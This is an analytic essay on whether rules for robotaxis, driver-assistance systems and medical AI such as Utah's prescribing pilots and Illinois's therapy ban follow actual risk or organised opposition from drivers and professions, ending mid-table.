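In the cities and years that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would be in about 6 over the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven. The national rate, based on about 40,000 deaths a year over 3.2 trillion miles, is 1.25 deaths per 100 million miles, or 3.4 over Waymo's distance. The estimates differ partly because the first counts each vehicle in a fatal crash and the second counts deaths, and partly because the national figure includes freeways, which are safer per mile.

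All the driverless-vehicle companies together had reported two deaths to federal regulators by June 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Suppose that both involved Waymo cars. If human drivers would have had 6 fatal crashes on average, the probability of seeing two or fewer by luck is

*e*⁻⁶ × (1 + 6 + 18) ≈ 6 per cent

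With an average of 3.4, it is 34 per cent. So Waymo's cars probably kill fewer people than human drivers do, but the company's record does not yet prove it. The evidence that they injure fewer people is much stronger.

Crash totals are a poor guide to the hazard. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that injury and damage incidents involving automated vehicles fell by more than 40 per cent, from about 9.4 per million miles in 2024 to 5.4 in 2025. But mileage rose about 3.3 times, so the number of incidents nearly doubled, and a reader of news reports would have seen a growing danger. Totals from before and after June 2025 are also not comparable, because NHTSA stopped requiring reports of many minor scrapes that month.

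### The same cars in different places

| Place | Proposal | Who resisted the vehicles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | Legalise driverless ride-hailing | App Drivers Union and other labour groups | Governor dropped it |
| New York State | Allow commercial pilots outside New York City | Taxi lobby, unions, the city's mayor | Governor withdrew it |
| Washington, D.C. | Admit robotaxis under permit | Labour groups and Uber | Revised bill caps fleets; not law by November 2026 |
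| Minneapolis | Require a paid human in each car | Four council members, citing safety and jobs | Still a proposal in September 2026 |
| California | Admit driverless trucks | Teamsters | Adopted; union sued |

The Massachusetts provision, part of an economic development bill called the Mass Wins Act, would have worked as an operating permit for companies like Waymo. The governor's office dropped it in the spring of 2026, but the reason became public only at the end of November. Wilkins reports that Mark Fagan, a transport consultant who teaches at Harvard, called unions "a pretty substantial voting bloc". This is the clearest win for organised drivers, and it came in the state where app drivers are best organised.

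New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, put a plan for robotaxi pilots into the January 2026 budget and withdrew it a month later. The plan already excluded New York City, the country's largest ride-hailing market. Waymo was by then selling more than 500,000 rides a week in ten other American cities, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026).

In Washington, the opponents got a compromise. Charles Allen, the councillor who chairs the transport committee, issued a revised bill in November after a ten-hour hearing with more than 80 witnesses. *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers' Right to Organize* (Rogers 2026) describes the changes. Each operator could run up to 200 vehicles, with a limit of 800 across the city. Raising the cap would take a new law, whereas the first draft let the transport department do it. Ride-hailing drivers, who generally cannot bargain collectively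 under federal law because they are contractors, would gain the right to organise. The revision also cut the fee for companies from 15 cents a mile to 7.5, and the application charge from $1 million to $15,000. Even if the council passes the bill in 2026, paid rides are unlikely before 2028.

The right to organise is unusual because it would strengthen the opponents. A union of Washington drivers would have dues and staff to draw on the next time the council discussed the cap.

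The Minneapolis ordinance would require every self-driving car to have a licensed driver who is paid at least the minimum wage and can take the controls immediately. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* that Waymo's policy manager called the ordinance a "de facto ban". The mayor has not endorsed it. Waymo was testing fewer than ten cars in the city, all with drivers, so the dispute began before anyone had lost a fare to Waymo.

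Other places have allowed the same cars. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 92 million driverless miles in Phoenix, 82 million around San Francisco, 67 million in Los Angeles, 21 million in Austin and 9 million in Atlanta. Arizona, Texas and Georgia, where unions are weak and the law restricts their power to make workers pay dues, have allowed the cars, as the opposition view predicts.

California fits the pattern less easily, because its unions are strong and yet it has more driverless miles than any other state. Timing helps to explain this. California's legislature authorised testing in 2012, years before a robotaxi carried a paying passenger, and its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) began admitting driverless cars in 2018. By the time drivers saw the threat, companies needed only a permit from an agency, whereas in Massachusetts and New York they needed a new law, which drivers could block.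 Opposition therefore seems most powerful where existing law already keeps the cars out.

The hazard also varies somewhat by place. Drivers' unions argue that the cars cannot handle severe weather, and Waymo cannot refute that with its data because its main cities get so little snow. But snow does not explain why the unions' home cities would want a cap or a paid monitor all year round, since a rule aimed at snow could keep the cars off the road only when it falls.

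### Uber's interest in human drivers

Uber is also an incumbent, since its business is an app that connects passengers with human drivers. It gave up trying to build a self-driving car and now wants laws requiring any robotaxi service to put human drivers on the same platform. Popa (2026), in *Uber lobbies to force robotaxis onto its app*, describes Uber's lobbying in New Jersey and Washington for what the company calls a "hybrid network".

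One New Jersey draft would require human drivers to handle 85 per cent of a company's rides for three years. Waymo has no human drivers to carry passengers, so it would have to recruit enough of them to provide several times as many rides as its robotaxis, or put its cars on a platform that already has drivers, such as Uber. In Washington, Uber has also fought against letting robotaxis run without a safety driver. This resembles Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, because Uber gains commercially from rules that others support to protect drivers or passengers.

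Uber's lobbying budget shows that it can spend heavily in Albany, but it is very weak evidence of who stopped the robotaxis. In the first half of 2026, Uber reported $10.3 million of lobbying in New York State and Waymo $1.1 million, according to *Uber and Waymo Have Spent More Than $15M This Year Lobbying* (Jefferson, 2026). Uber got most of the changes to car insurance law that it wanted, while Waymo's plan collapsed. But $9.1 million of Uber's money went to a group campaigning on insurance, and Hochul withdrew the robotaxi plan in February, early in the period.

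A separate New Jersey bill would hurt a different company, Tesla. It would require a driverless car to carry cameras and two other kinds of sensor, in practice radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Tesla's robotaxis use only cameras, so Popa (2026), in *New Jersey's robotaxi bill could ban Tesla over lidar*, concludes that they could not operate there without new hardware. The bill's sponsor, Andrew Zwicker, is a physicist, and backup sensors are a plausible safety measure. Whatever his reasons, the requirement would also favour companies that already fit them.

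### Why the Teamsters lost on trucks

Until April 2026 California was the only state that barred large driverless vehicles, partly because of long-running union objections, according to E&E News' *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. The Teamsters fought to keep the ban, and at a rally in January 2023 their western vice-president, Lindsay Dougherty, warned that "if we lose this, we're never getting them back" (Fortune, 2023). The legislature passed bills in 2023 and 2024 requiring a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both.

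On 28 April 2026 the DMV lifted the ban. A company must first test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a driver, then 500,000 without one, with at least 100,000 miles of each stage in California. It must also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe. Driverless trucks may not carry hazardous materials, bulk liquids or oversized loads, and must mostly keep off roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

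In August the union sued to have the rules repealed. The Teamsters (2026) argue that the DMV ignored the danger to other motorists from trucks that companies are still testing and nobody has fully vetted. Peter Finn, the union's California co-chair, said that Waymo's cars already endanger the public and that the dangers grow with trucks up to 16 times heavier at highway speed. The union wants a study and a public debate before the trucks arrive. In the same statement, it calls the trucks an existential threat to its members' livelihoods.

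Finn's claim about Waymo does not fit the crash rates, but the point about weight is sound. The energy in a crash is proportional to weight and to the square of speed, so an 80,000-pound truck at 65 miles per hour carries about 55 times the energy of a 5,000-pound car at 35. A driverless truck that crashed as rarely as a Waymo could still kill more people.

The union also has a case that testing will not settle whether the trucks are safe. At a round figure of one death per 100 million miles, a truck would have a 99 per cent chance of finishing a million test miles without killing anyone, and a truck ten times as deadly would still have a 90 per cent chance. The mileage requirement can expose a truck that crashes often, but to judge the risk of fatal crashes the DMV has to rely on the safety case and on the trucks' record once they are in use.

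The lawsuit concerns procedure. The DMV used a shortened process meant for rules with less than $50 million in economic effects in the first year, and estimated that no jobs would be lost. According to Missoula Current, the union argues that companies will invest hundreds of millions of dollars in the state, which would require a full economic assessment. Bonk reports that about half of the 400,000 jobs the union says are at risk belong to self-employed drivers.

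R Street Institute's *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) accepts that the union's complaint about procedure may have merit. But it notes that the union has asked the court to repeal the rules rather than order the missing study, and concludes that the talk of safety conceals an argument about jobs. The request for repeal does suggest that the union wants the ban back, but that doesn't make the arithmetic about test miles wrong.

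Days after the Teamsters sued, the DMV gave the first test permits to the truck companies Aurora and Kodiak, according to *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026). Xavier Becerra, then a candidate for governor, promised to reverse the rules if elected.

The truck rules count against the simple version of the opposition view. A large union with a sympathetic legislature could not stop the DMV from replacing a ban (4 on the rule-strength scale) with prior approval (3). But the union probably helped to delay the change, since California allowed driverless trucks eight years after it allowed driverless cars. It also matters that an agency made the decision, because the union had been winning in the legislature. After the DMV acted, the union complained that so large a change belonged in the legislature, in a statement printed in Used Car News' *Union Group Slams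 Truck Regulations*.

### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by GM's subsidiary Cruise. The robotaxi stopped, then moved off and dragged her 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, amid claims that the company had shown officials a video and paused it before the dragging began. Cruise never got the permits back, and GM closed the service.

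Waymo ran the same kind of service as Cruise in the same city, under the same regulators and with opposition from the same drivers, yet it kept its permits and expanded. Opposition therefore cannot explain why only Cruise lost its permits. A visible injury and an apparent attempt to hide part of it explain the difference much better.

The Cruise case also supports the idea that regulators protect their reputations. In August 2023 California's utilities commission let Cruise run a paid service around the clock. Within days its cars blocked emergency crews, froze at junctions and collided with a fire engine. The DMV's only formal powers were to suspend or revoke a permit. It was unwilling to do either, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet. It suspended the permits only after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, when leaving them in place would have looked like negligence. The DMV had acted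 against only one other company, Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in 2021.

Much of the pressure in San Francisco came from people who stood to lose no income. The county transport authority objected to Waymo's expansion in January 2023, listing emergency calls about cars that blocked traffic, sometimes for hours. After the city's public safety officials raised concerns, legislators passed a law in 2024 that lets the police report traffic violations by driverless cars and lets emergency crews order the cars away. The April 2026 rules gave the DMV powers short of suspension, such as limiting a company's fleet, area or hours.

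Cruise's robotaxis no longer run, but GM now uses their technology in Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system for private cars that needs no permit of the kind Cruise lost.

### Driver assistance and the people who pressed for rules

Federal law has no design standard specific to driver assistance. Carmakers certify their own cars, so a new version of the software can reach the road without approval.

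The known deaths date back to May 2016, when a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot write rules, recommended in 2017 that six carmakers limit such systems to the roads they were designed for and do more to check that drivers are paying attention. By early 2020 all of them except Tesla had replied formally.

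NHTSA, which does have powers over carmakers, began investigating Autopilot in 2021. It closed the case in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse by drivers apparently played a part. Tesla had by then recalled about 2 million cars to strengthen driver warnings, and NHTSA opened another inquiry into whether the recall had worked. In October 2024 it began investigating crashes of Tesla's more advanced system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), in poor visibility, one of which had killed a pedestrian. A year later it began investigating the same system, in about 2.9 million cars, for running red lights and breaking other traffic laws. The fatal crashes that Tesla reported in August and September 2026 came after the recall and after all four investigations had begun.

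Several groups pressed for more:

- Families' lawyers won the largest sum. In August 2025 a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a 2019 Autopilot crash that killed a young woman standing by the road.
- IIHS tested how well 14 systems kept drivers attentive and in 2024 rated 11 of them poor.
- Senators Ed Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked the Federal Trade Commission in 2021 to investigate how Tesla advertised its systems.
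- The Dawn Project, a campaign group, bought Super Bowl advertising in 2023 that showed a Tesla failing to stop for child-sized dummies. Its founder, Dan O'Dowd, runs a company that sells software to other carmakers, so this campaigner has a commercial interest of his own.

The theory of policy entrepreneurs predicts advocates like these, and they had deaths, villains and publicity to work with. So far they have obtained recalls, damages and a federal requirement to report crashes, but no general standard for how a system must monitor the driver. By contrast, Nader got a statute within a year of publishing his book, against carmakers that hardly knew how to lobby.

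California's case against Tesla shows how much depended on legal powers. In 2022 the DMV accused the company of misleading buyers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". A judge found against Tesla in late 2025 and proposed suspending its licences to make and sell cars in the state for 30 days. The DMV gave Tesla time to change its marketing, and the company did so and avoided the halt to sales (Insurance Journal, *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs*, 2026).

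The DMV had suspended Cruise about three weeks after one pedestrian was injured. Its case against Tesla, whose system had been engaged in many fatal crashes, took more than three years and ended with a change of wording. No drivers' union decided either case. The cases differed because a driverless car needs the DMV's permission to operate, while a car with driver assistance has a licensed human at the wheel, whom the law treats as the driver. The DMV could therefore act against the Tesla system only through the rules on advertising.

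Driver assistance may still make driving safer overall, but crash reports without mileage are not enough to tell. Tesla releases its own figures for miles between crashes, but drivers use the systems heavily on freeways, where crashes are rarer for everyone. The 13 fatal crashes and the two deaths reported for driverless vehicles are totals, not rates. The two deaths also do not show that the software failed, because companies must report a fatal crash whoever caused it.

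### Would a cap or a compulsory human prevent injuries?

Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, and it had about 4,000 cars by September, which works out to roughly 50,000 miles per car per year. At that rate, Washington's 800 robotaxis would drive about 40 million miles a year. If they did as well as Waymo has elsewhere, and each mile replaced one that a person would have driven, the city would have about 124 fewer injury crashes a year. For every further 800 cars that the cap kept out, the city would have about 124 more injury crashes a year than if they were allowed.

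That assumption is too generous, because some robotaxi miles replace nothing. In California, passengers were on board for only 32.3 million of the 61.5 million miles that Waymo drove between 2023 and September 2025, and some of them would otherwise have walked or taken a bus. Suppose a share *r* of robotaxi miles replaces human driving. Injuries fall as long as

*r* × 3.77 > 0.67, which means *r* > 18 per cent

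Cars like Waymo's carry passengers for about half of their miles, so they reduce injuries overall if at least a third of those passenger miles replace human-driven ones. That is probably the case, because many of their passengers already use human-driven taxis and ride-hailing cars. A cap that keeps these cars out would then increase injuries.

A cap on fleet size does limit how many cars can fail at once, a risk that crash rates don't measure. When the power went out in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold. A smaller fleet would have blocked fewer streets. But California deals with the problem without fixing the number of cars in advance. It requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds and lets the DMV shrink a fleet that causes trouble.

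Requiring a human operator is useful while a company is still testing, and even California's rules for admitting driverless cars begin with a driver on board. But an operator does not guarantee safety. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a safety operator in the driver's seat, who had been looking at a phone. Once the software is better than an average driver, the operator has fewer errors to catch and more reason to stop watching. The requirement also removes most of the savings that make robotaxis worth running. If Waymo is right that the Minneapolis proposal amounts to a ban, passengers there would keep riding with human drivers, and the proposal would have the same effect on injuries as a ban.

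None of this applies to trucks. Driverless trucks have not driven enough miles for anyone to estimate their injury rate, and a human in the cab may well prevent some deaths.

If the purpose is to protect drivers' incomes, there are ways to do it without keeping safer cars off the road. Washington's bill, for example, would for three years put a quarter of the robotaxi fees left after costs toward retraining displaced drivers.

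### Scoring the two products

| | Robotaxis | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | For Waymo, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers | Unknown, because mileage is missing |
| Worst plausible case | Several deaths in a crash, or a fault that stops a whole fleet | Several deaths in a crash, or a fault in millions of cars |
| People exposed | About 4,000 Waymo cars, in a few cities | About 2 million cars in one Tesla recall, nationwide |
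| Organised opposition | Strong: drivers' unions, taxi firms and Uber | None from a displaced trade |
| Rule strength | 3 in California; in effect 4 in New York and Massachusetts | 1 federally |

The stricter rules fall on the product with the better-documented safety record and the stronger opponents. Differences in hazard would not predict that. Opposition would, but so would existing law, because states already license drivers and must decide how to treat a car without one. Comparing states helps separate these two explanations. In both Texas and Massachusetts, robotaxis raise the question of who is driving, but of the two, only Texas has them on the road.

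Washington's bill offers a smaller comparison of the same kind. The first draft also covered automated driving systems in privately owned cars and would have required the systems' developers to register and accept liability for crashes. These cars threaten few drivers' jobs. The revised bill kept the permits and liability rules for fleets and tightened their cap, but it replaced the section on private cars with a study due by 2028. However, self-driving private cars were still rare, so the council could postpone that decision with little consequence.

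## Medical AI: do the rules that professions seek follow the risk to patients?

Drivers gain little from robotaxis, but doctors buy medical AI and use it every day. A profession may welcome one program and fight another, depending on whether the program helps its members, does their work without them or lets an insurer overrule them. Some programs threaten no profession's interests. If professions press for rules mainly to protect patients, the strictest rules they win should cover the programs that harm patients most.

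### Software that helps clinicians

Software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. The maker of a moderate-risk device usually gets the FDA's permission through 510(k) clearance, by showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. High-risk devices need clinical evidence, but the FDA has put most AI devices in the moderate class, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

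The FDA had authorised 1,614 AI devices by September 2026, according to Mesko's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. Of these, 1,553 came through the 510(k) pathway and 1,230 were for radiology. None used generative AI, the kind of model behind chatbots.

Equivalence to an older product is a weaker test than it sounds, because the older product may have little evidence behind it. If each new program missed one more cancer in every 100 than the program before it, and reviewers treated each difference as negligible, the fifth successor would miss five more in every 100 than the original.

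*1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026) searched for trials of every AI device authorised by December 2025. It found registered trials for 34 of the 1,357, and only three of those trials measured outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as death or serious illness. The search relied largely on trial numbers in the FDA's own summaries, so it probably missed some. But *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* also found few trials. Makers reported a formal clinical trial for 8.6 per cent of those devices and no clinical testing at all for 22.8 per cent.

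Missing evidence does not mean the devices do harm. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who used AI to read mammograms found 29 per cent more cancers than pairs of radiologists working without it, with a similar rate of false alarms. But Abulibdeh and colleagues cite a sepsis-detection program, used in more than half of American hospitals, that missed 67 per cent of patients with the condition while raising alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital patients.

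Recalls give a rough measure of faults. Of 950 AI devices authorised by November 2024, 60 were involved in 182 recalls, according to MedTech Dive, and 43 per cent of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Devices without clinical validation were recalled more often than others. The most common reason was a diagnostic or measurement error. Recalls cover only faults that somebody noticed, and many of those faults injured nobody.

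On 6 January 2026 the FDA loosened its guidance on software that supports clinical decisions and on "wellness" products such as fitness trackers. Commissioner Martin Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency did not ask for public comment, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for changes of this size. The FDA will not enforce device rules against some software that predicts medical events, or against some wearable monitors. Akin Gump's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness* (2026) adds that the agency withdrew its guidance on clinically evaluating medical software. *FDA’s Recent Updates to General Wellness and Clinical Decision Support Policies*, from another law firm, Honigman, argues that the changes add flexibility in places but do not rewrite the policy.

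No profession loses income to a wristband that estimates blood pressure, so the opposition view predicts that few organised groups would resist this change. Public interest theory could also justify the change if the products are as low-risk as the FDA believes.

### Software that would do licensed work

Illinois banned AI therapy on 1 August 2025. Therapists may still use AI for scheduling, billing and records, but software may not conduct therapy, diagnose a patient or write a treatment plan. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 1806* (2025) lists Representative Bob Morgan and Senator Ram Villivalam as the bill's chief sponsors. Many social workers earn their living as therapists, and the Illinois chapter of the National Association of Social Workers initiated the bill, according to its announcement, *HB1806 Passes on the House Floor*.

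The association is open about its interest. NASW-IL's *Governor Pritzker Signs Groundbreaking HB1806* (2025) tells readers that membership helps it to "push for legislation that supports and protects the profession". The association's director of legislative affairs called the law a win for "both public protection and professional integrity" in a press release from the state regulator, IDFPR (2025). The regulator can fine violators up to $10,000.

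Both chambers passed the bill unanimously. That could mean the social workers were powerful, but it also suggests that hardly anyone influential opposed the bill. The makers of therapy chatbots were small companies with few employees in Illinois, and Callander expects strict rules to be easiest to pass in that situation.

Illinois's ban does not depend on how well a product works. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use a therapy chatbot for four weeks or to join a waiting list. Among chatbot users with depression, symptoms fell by 51 per cent on average, considerably more than on the waiting list. The trial does not establish that the chatbot would be safe alone, because researchers watched the conversations and could step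 in, and it did not compare the chatbot with a human therapist. Illinois would forbid the product even if a later trial resolved both questions in its favour.

Laws that reserve professional titles are milder. Oregon barred software in 2025 from calling itself a nurse. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* describes such laws as efforts "to protect practitioners and ensure that licenses stay attached to humans". A title law does not stop software from giving the advice a nurse would give. It helps patients know that the advice is not coming from a nurse, so it is closer to a disclosure rule, which scores 1, than to a ban.

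Prescribing is the most valuable of the licensed acts at stake. The Healthy Technology Act, introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs where both the state and the FDA had authorised it. Utah went ahead with AI prescribing without waiting for Congress.

### Utah's prescribing pilots

In January 2026 Utah let an AI system made by Doctronic renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. State law did not allow this, so officials used a scheme that lets the state's AI office suspend laws for companies that agree to conditions. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) explains that Utah promised not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company kept to the contract. The system may not start new prescriptions or handle controlled substances. The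 FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* summarises the published results, which cover the first five months, when a doctor checked every decision. The AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the first doctor agreed with 91 per cent of those recommendations. Where the first doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two approved 97 per cent of the recommended renewals, and neither approved the other 3 per cent, or about 2 per cent of all requests. Doctors thought the AI was overly cautious in 31 per cent of the cases where it declined to renew.

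These figures measure agreement, not harm to patients. The doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. Nobody gave the same requests to doctors working without the AI, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement is normal.

The planned checks are also too small to rule out rare errors. A doctor reviews the first 250 patients, and after that the company checks only a sample of decisions. If the true rate of serious error were 1.2 per cent, the chance of finding none in 250 patients would be

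0.988²⁵⁰ ≈ 5 per cent

So a perfect record in the first phase would still be consistent with up to about 12 serious errors in every 1,000 renewals.

In April, Utah's Medical Licensing Board, which had learned of the pilot only after it started, asked the state to suspend it. State officials replied that doctors were still checking every recommendation, and News From The States reported that the officials had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But an outside team hired to attack the system had found possible weaknesses under deliberate misuse. In June, the American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

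Utah's pilots have since expanded. In October, the state let Nolla Health's AI write first prescriptions for acne under doctors' oversight, with prices starting at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). By then, four companies had pilots and two of the state's large hospital systems had signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

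Organised doctors therefore lost in Utah, at least for now, much as the Teamsters lost to California's DMV. Both states let an agency decide without a new vote in the legislature. But the doctors won a joint working group with the AI office, which gives the licensing board some say over what happens next.

### Insurers' refusals

American health insurers review many treatments before agreeing to pay for them, and some use AI to help. California's SB 1120 of 2024, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, prohibits insurers from refusing, delaying or reducing care based on an algorithm alone. A licensed clinician must decide whether the treatment is medically necessary.

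The California Medical Association, which represents doctors, was the bill's outside sponsor, which in California means the group that proposes a bill. *CMA bill to ensure health plan use of AI doesn't interfere* (2024) is the association's own account of its testimony for the bill. Hospitals, patient groups and dozens of physicians' organisations backed it, while insurance groups opposed it, according to *New Cal Law Will Restrict AI in Prior Authorization, Coverage Decisions* (2024).

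Treating doctors lose fees when an insurer refuses to pay, and time when they appeal, though they do not lose their jobs to this software. The association's campaign went well beyond AI. Its *2025 Legislative Wrap Up* (2025) describes four further bills on insurers' reviews, meant partly to free doctors from paperwork. Patients want the same thing here, since they may go without treatment when an insurer refuses to pay.

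Anna Yap, an emergency physician who testified for the association, also made a good argument about regulation. She noted that the FDA evaluates the AI that doctors use but not the tools that insurers use, the Mountain View Voice reported. A program that helps an insurer refuse to pay for removing a tumour therefore doesn't need the clearance required for one that helps a radiologist find it.

Supporters had much weaker evidence that AI was causing wrongful denials. InsuranceNewsNet's *New California law prohibits using AI as basis to deny health insurance* cites a nurses' union figure that insurers deny about 26 per cent of claims, and Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the bill, cited 49 million denials nationwide in 2021. Both figures include denials made by people and denials that were correct. To measure the hazard, a researcher would have to ask independent doctors to review random samples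 of denials made with and without AI, and compare what share of each they would overturn.

A human decision-maker offers little protection if they barely look at the case. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. SB 1120 tries to prevent this by requiring the clinician to consider the patient's own records. It also allows audits, and Fenwick's *California’s SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review* notes that wilful violations carry penalties. *This New Year California Imposes Guardrails on the Use of AI*, from the law firm Proskauer, criticises some duties as vague, such as the duty not to cause harm "directly or indirectly".

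Governor Newsom signed the bill in September 2024, before the killing of UnitedHealthcare's Brian Thompson that December set off public anger at insurers. The reaction to the killing therefore cannot explain the California law, but it may have helped similar laws pass in Arizona, Maryland, Nebraska and Texas in 2025.

### Notes and health advice

Many doctors now use software that listens to appointments and drafts the notes. It takes work from human scribes, who have no licence to defend. In 2016 Congress excluded record-keeping and administrative software from the definition of a medical device, and the Illinois therapy law leaves note-taking alone, as OPEN MINDS's *Eyes on AI* points out.

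Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had clinicians check 12,999 sentences in AI-written notes for *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs for medical text summarisation* (2025). They found invented material in 1.47 per cent of the sentences and judged 44 per cent of those errors serious enough to affect diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. The notes averaged about 29 sentences, so if errors fall at random, roughly one note in three contains invented material and about one in six contains a serious error. Doctors are supposed to correct the draft before signing it, so the harm depends on how carefully they read. Some of the researchers worked for a company that sells such software, which gives them a reason to understate the problem.

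General chatbots reach far more people. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three chatbots, and a control group used their usual methods at home. Given the scenarios directly, the chatbots named a relevant condition 94.9 per cent of the time. People using the same chatbots did so less than 34.5 per cent of the time, no better than the control group. Many users left out important details or did not recognise the right answer when they got it.

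The chatbots in that study date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. The comparison with the control group also matters for judging the hazard, because most of these people would otherwise have used a search engine. But the result suggests that a company cannot show that a health chatbot is safe by giving it a medical exam.

The FDA could regulate some of the medical advice AI gives patients, because its exemption for decision-support software covers only advice to health professionals who can check the reasoning. A company selling a chatbot to diagnose patients would need the agency's permission, but a company selling a general assistant that people ask about chest pain usually does not. Patients can therefore use uncleared chatbots for free, although hospitals cannot buy a cleared diagnostic one because the FDA has not yet authorised any generative AI device.

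In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI. It raises the idea of testing such devices somewhat as medical schools and boards test doctors. It also suggests that products for patients may need tighter controls, because patients are worse at spotting mistakes, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Such controls would link the rules more closely to the risk than any of the profession-backed laws do. But the paper proposes no change in policy, according to the agency's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards, as Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*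 (2026) explains.

### The professions' case and its critics

The professions' best argument is about accountability. A doctor has years of supervised training, owes a duty to each patient, and can lose a licence or a lawsuit after a bad decision. It is not clear who would be accountable if software made the same decision. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled this, mostly because nobody has asked them to. Doctronic has bought malpractice insurance for its AI, which may compensate an injured patient but would leave a licensing board with no one to discipline.

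The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest American doctors' organisation, does not oppose AI in general. It has asked for FDA oversight of generative AI according to risk, and in October it published a framework under which AI would have to earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). But it holds that AI cannot have a physician's licence. Its chief executive, John Whyte, asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency department (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*). That is a reasonable question about emergencies, but it has little bearing on acne or a repeat prescription for blood-pressure tablets.

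Radiologists make a similar distinction. The American College of Radiology runs a catalogue of cleared radiology AI products, but in June 2020 it and the Radiological Society of North America warned the FDA that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of software that reads scans without a radiologist unless it required more rigorous testing and monitoring.

This pattern is consistent with professions protecting their income, but also with a sincere concern for safety, because a clinician who checks the output can catch mistakes. In an opinion piece that Owens describes, Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and other writers argue that AI already rivals or outperforms doctors at tasks such as diagnosis and choosing treatments. Keeping a doctor involved could then make care worse, especially if doctors lose their own skills by relying on AI. The writers expect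 autonomous systems to be ready for some real medical work by 2030.

The critics' other point is that many patients have no doctor to fall back on. Drug Topics (2026) puts the number of Utah residents affected by a shortage of mental health care at about 500,000. Suppose that, among 1,000 patients who need a renewal, 2 come to serious harm if a doctor handles it, 6 if software does, and 20 if they go without the drug. Let *q* be the share of the software's users who would otherwise get a doctor. A ban is safer only if

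2*q* + 20(1 − *q*) < 6, which means *q* > 78 per cent

On these invented numbers, the doctor is three times as safe as the software, but a ban would still be wrong unless nearly four in five users could easily see a doctor. Utah has collected figures on agreement between doctors and the AI, but a decision about the pilots also needs an estimate of *q*. Doctors who want strict rules would have a stronger case if they also supported increasing the supply of human care.

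### Scoring the four groups

| | Assists clinicians | Does licensed work | Helps insurers refuse care | Writes notes or gives general advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of harm | Injury rate unknown; makers recalled about 6% of devices | Injury rate unknown; in Utah, neither doctor approved 3% of recommended renewals | Unknown | Injury rate unknown; serious errors in about one draft note in six; advice no better than users' usual sources |
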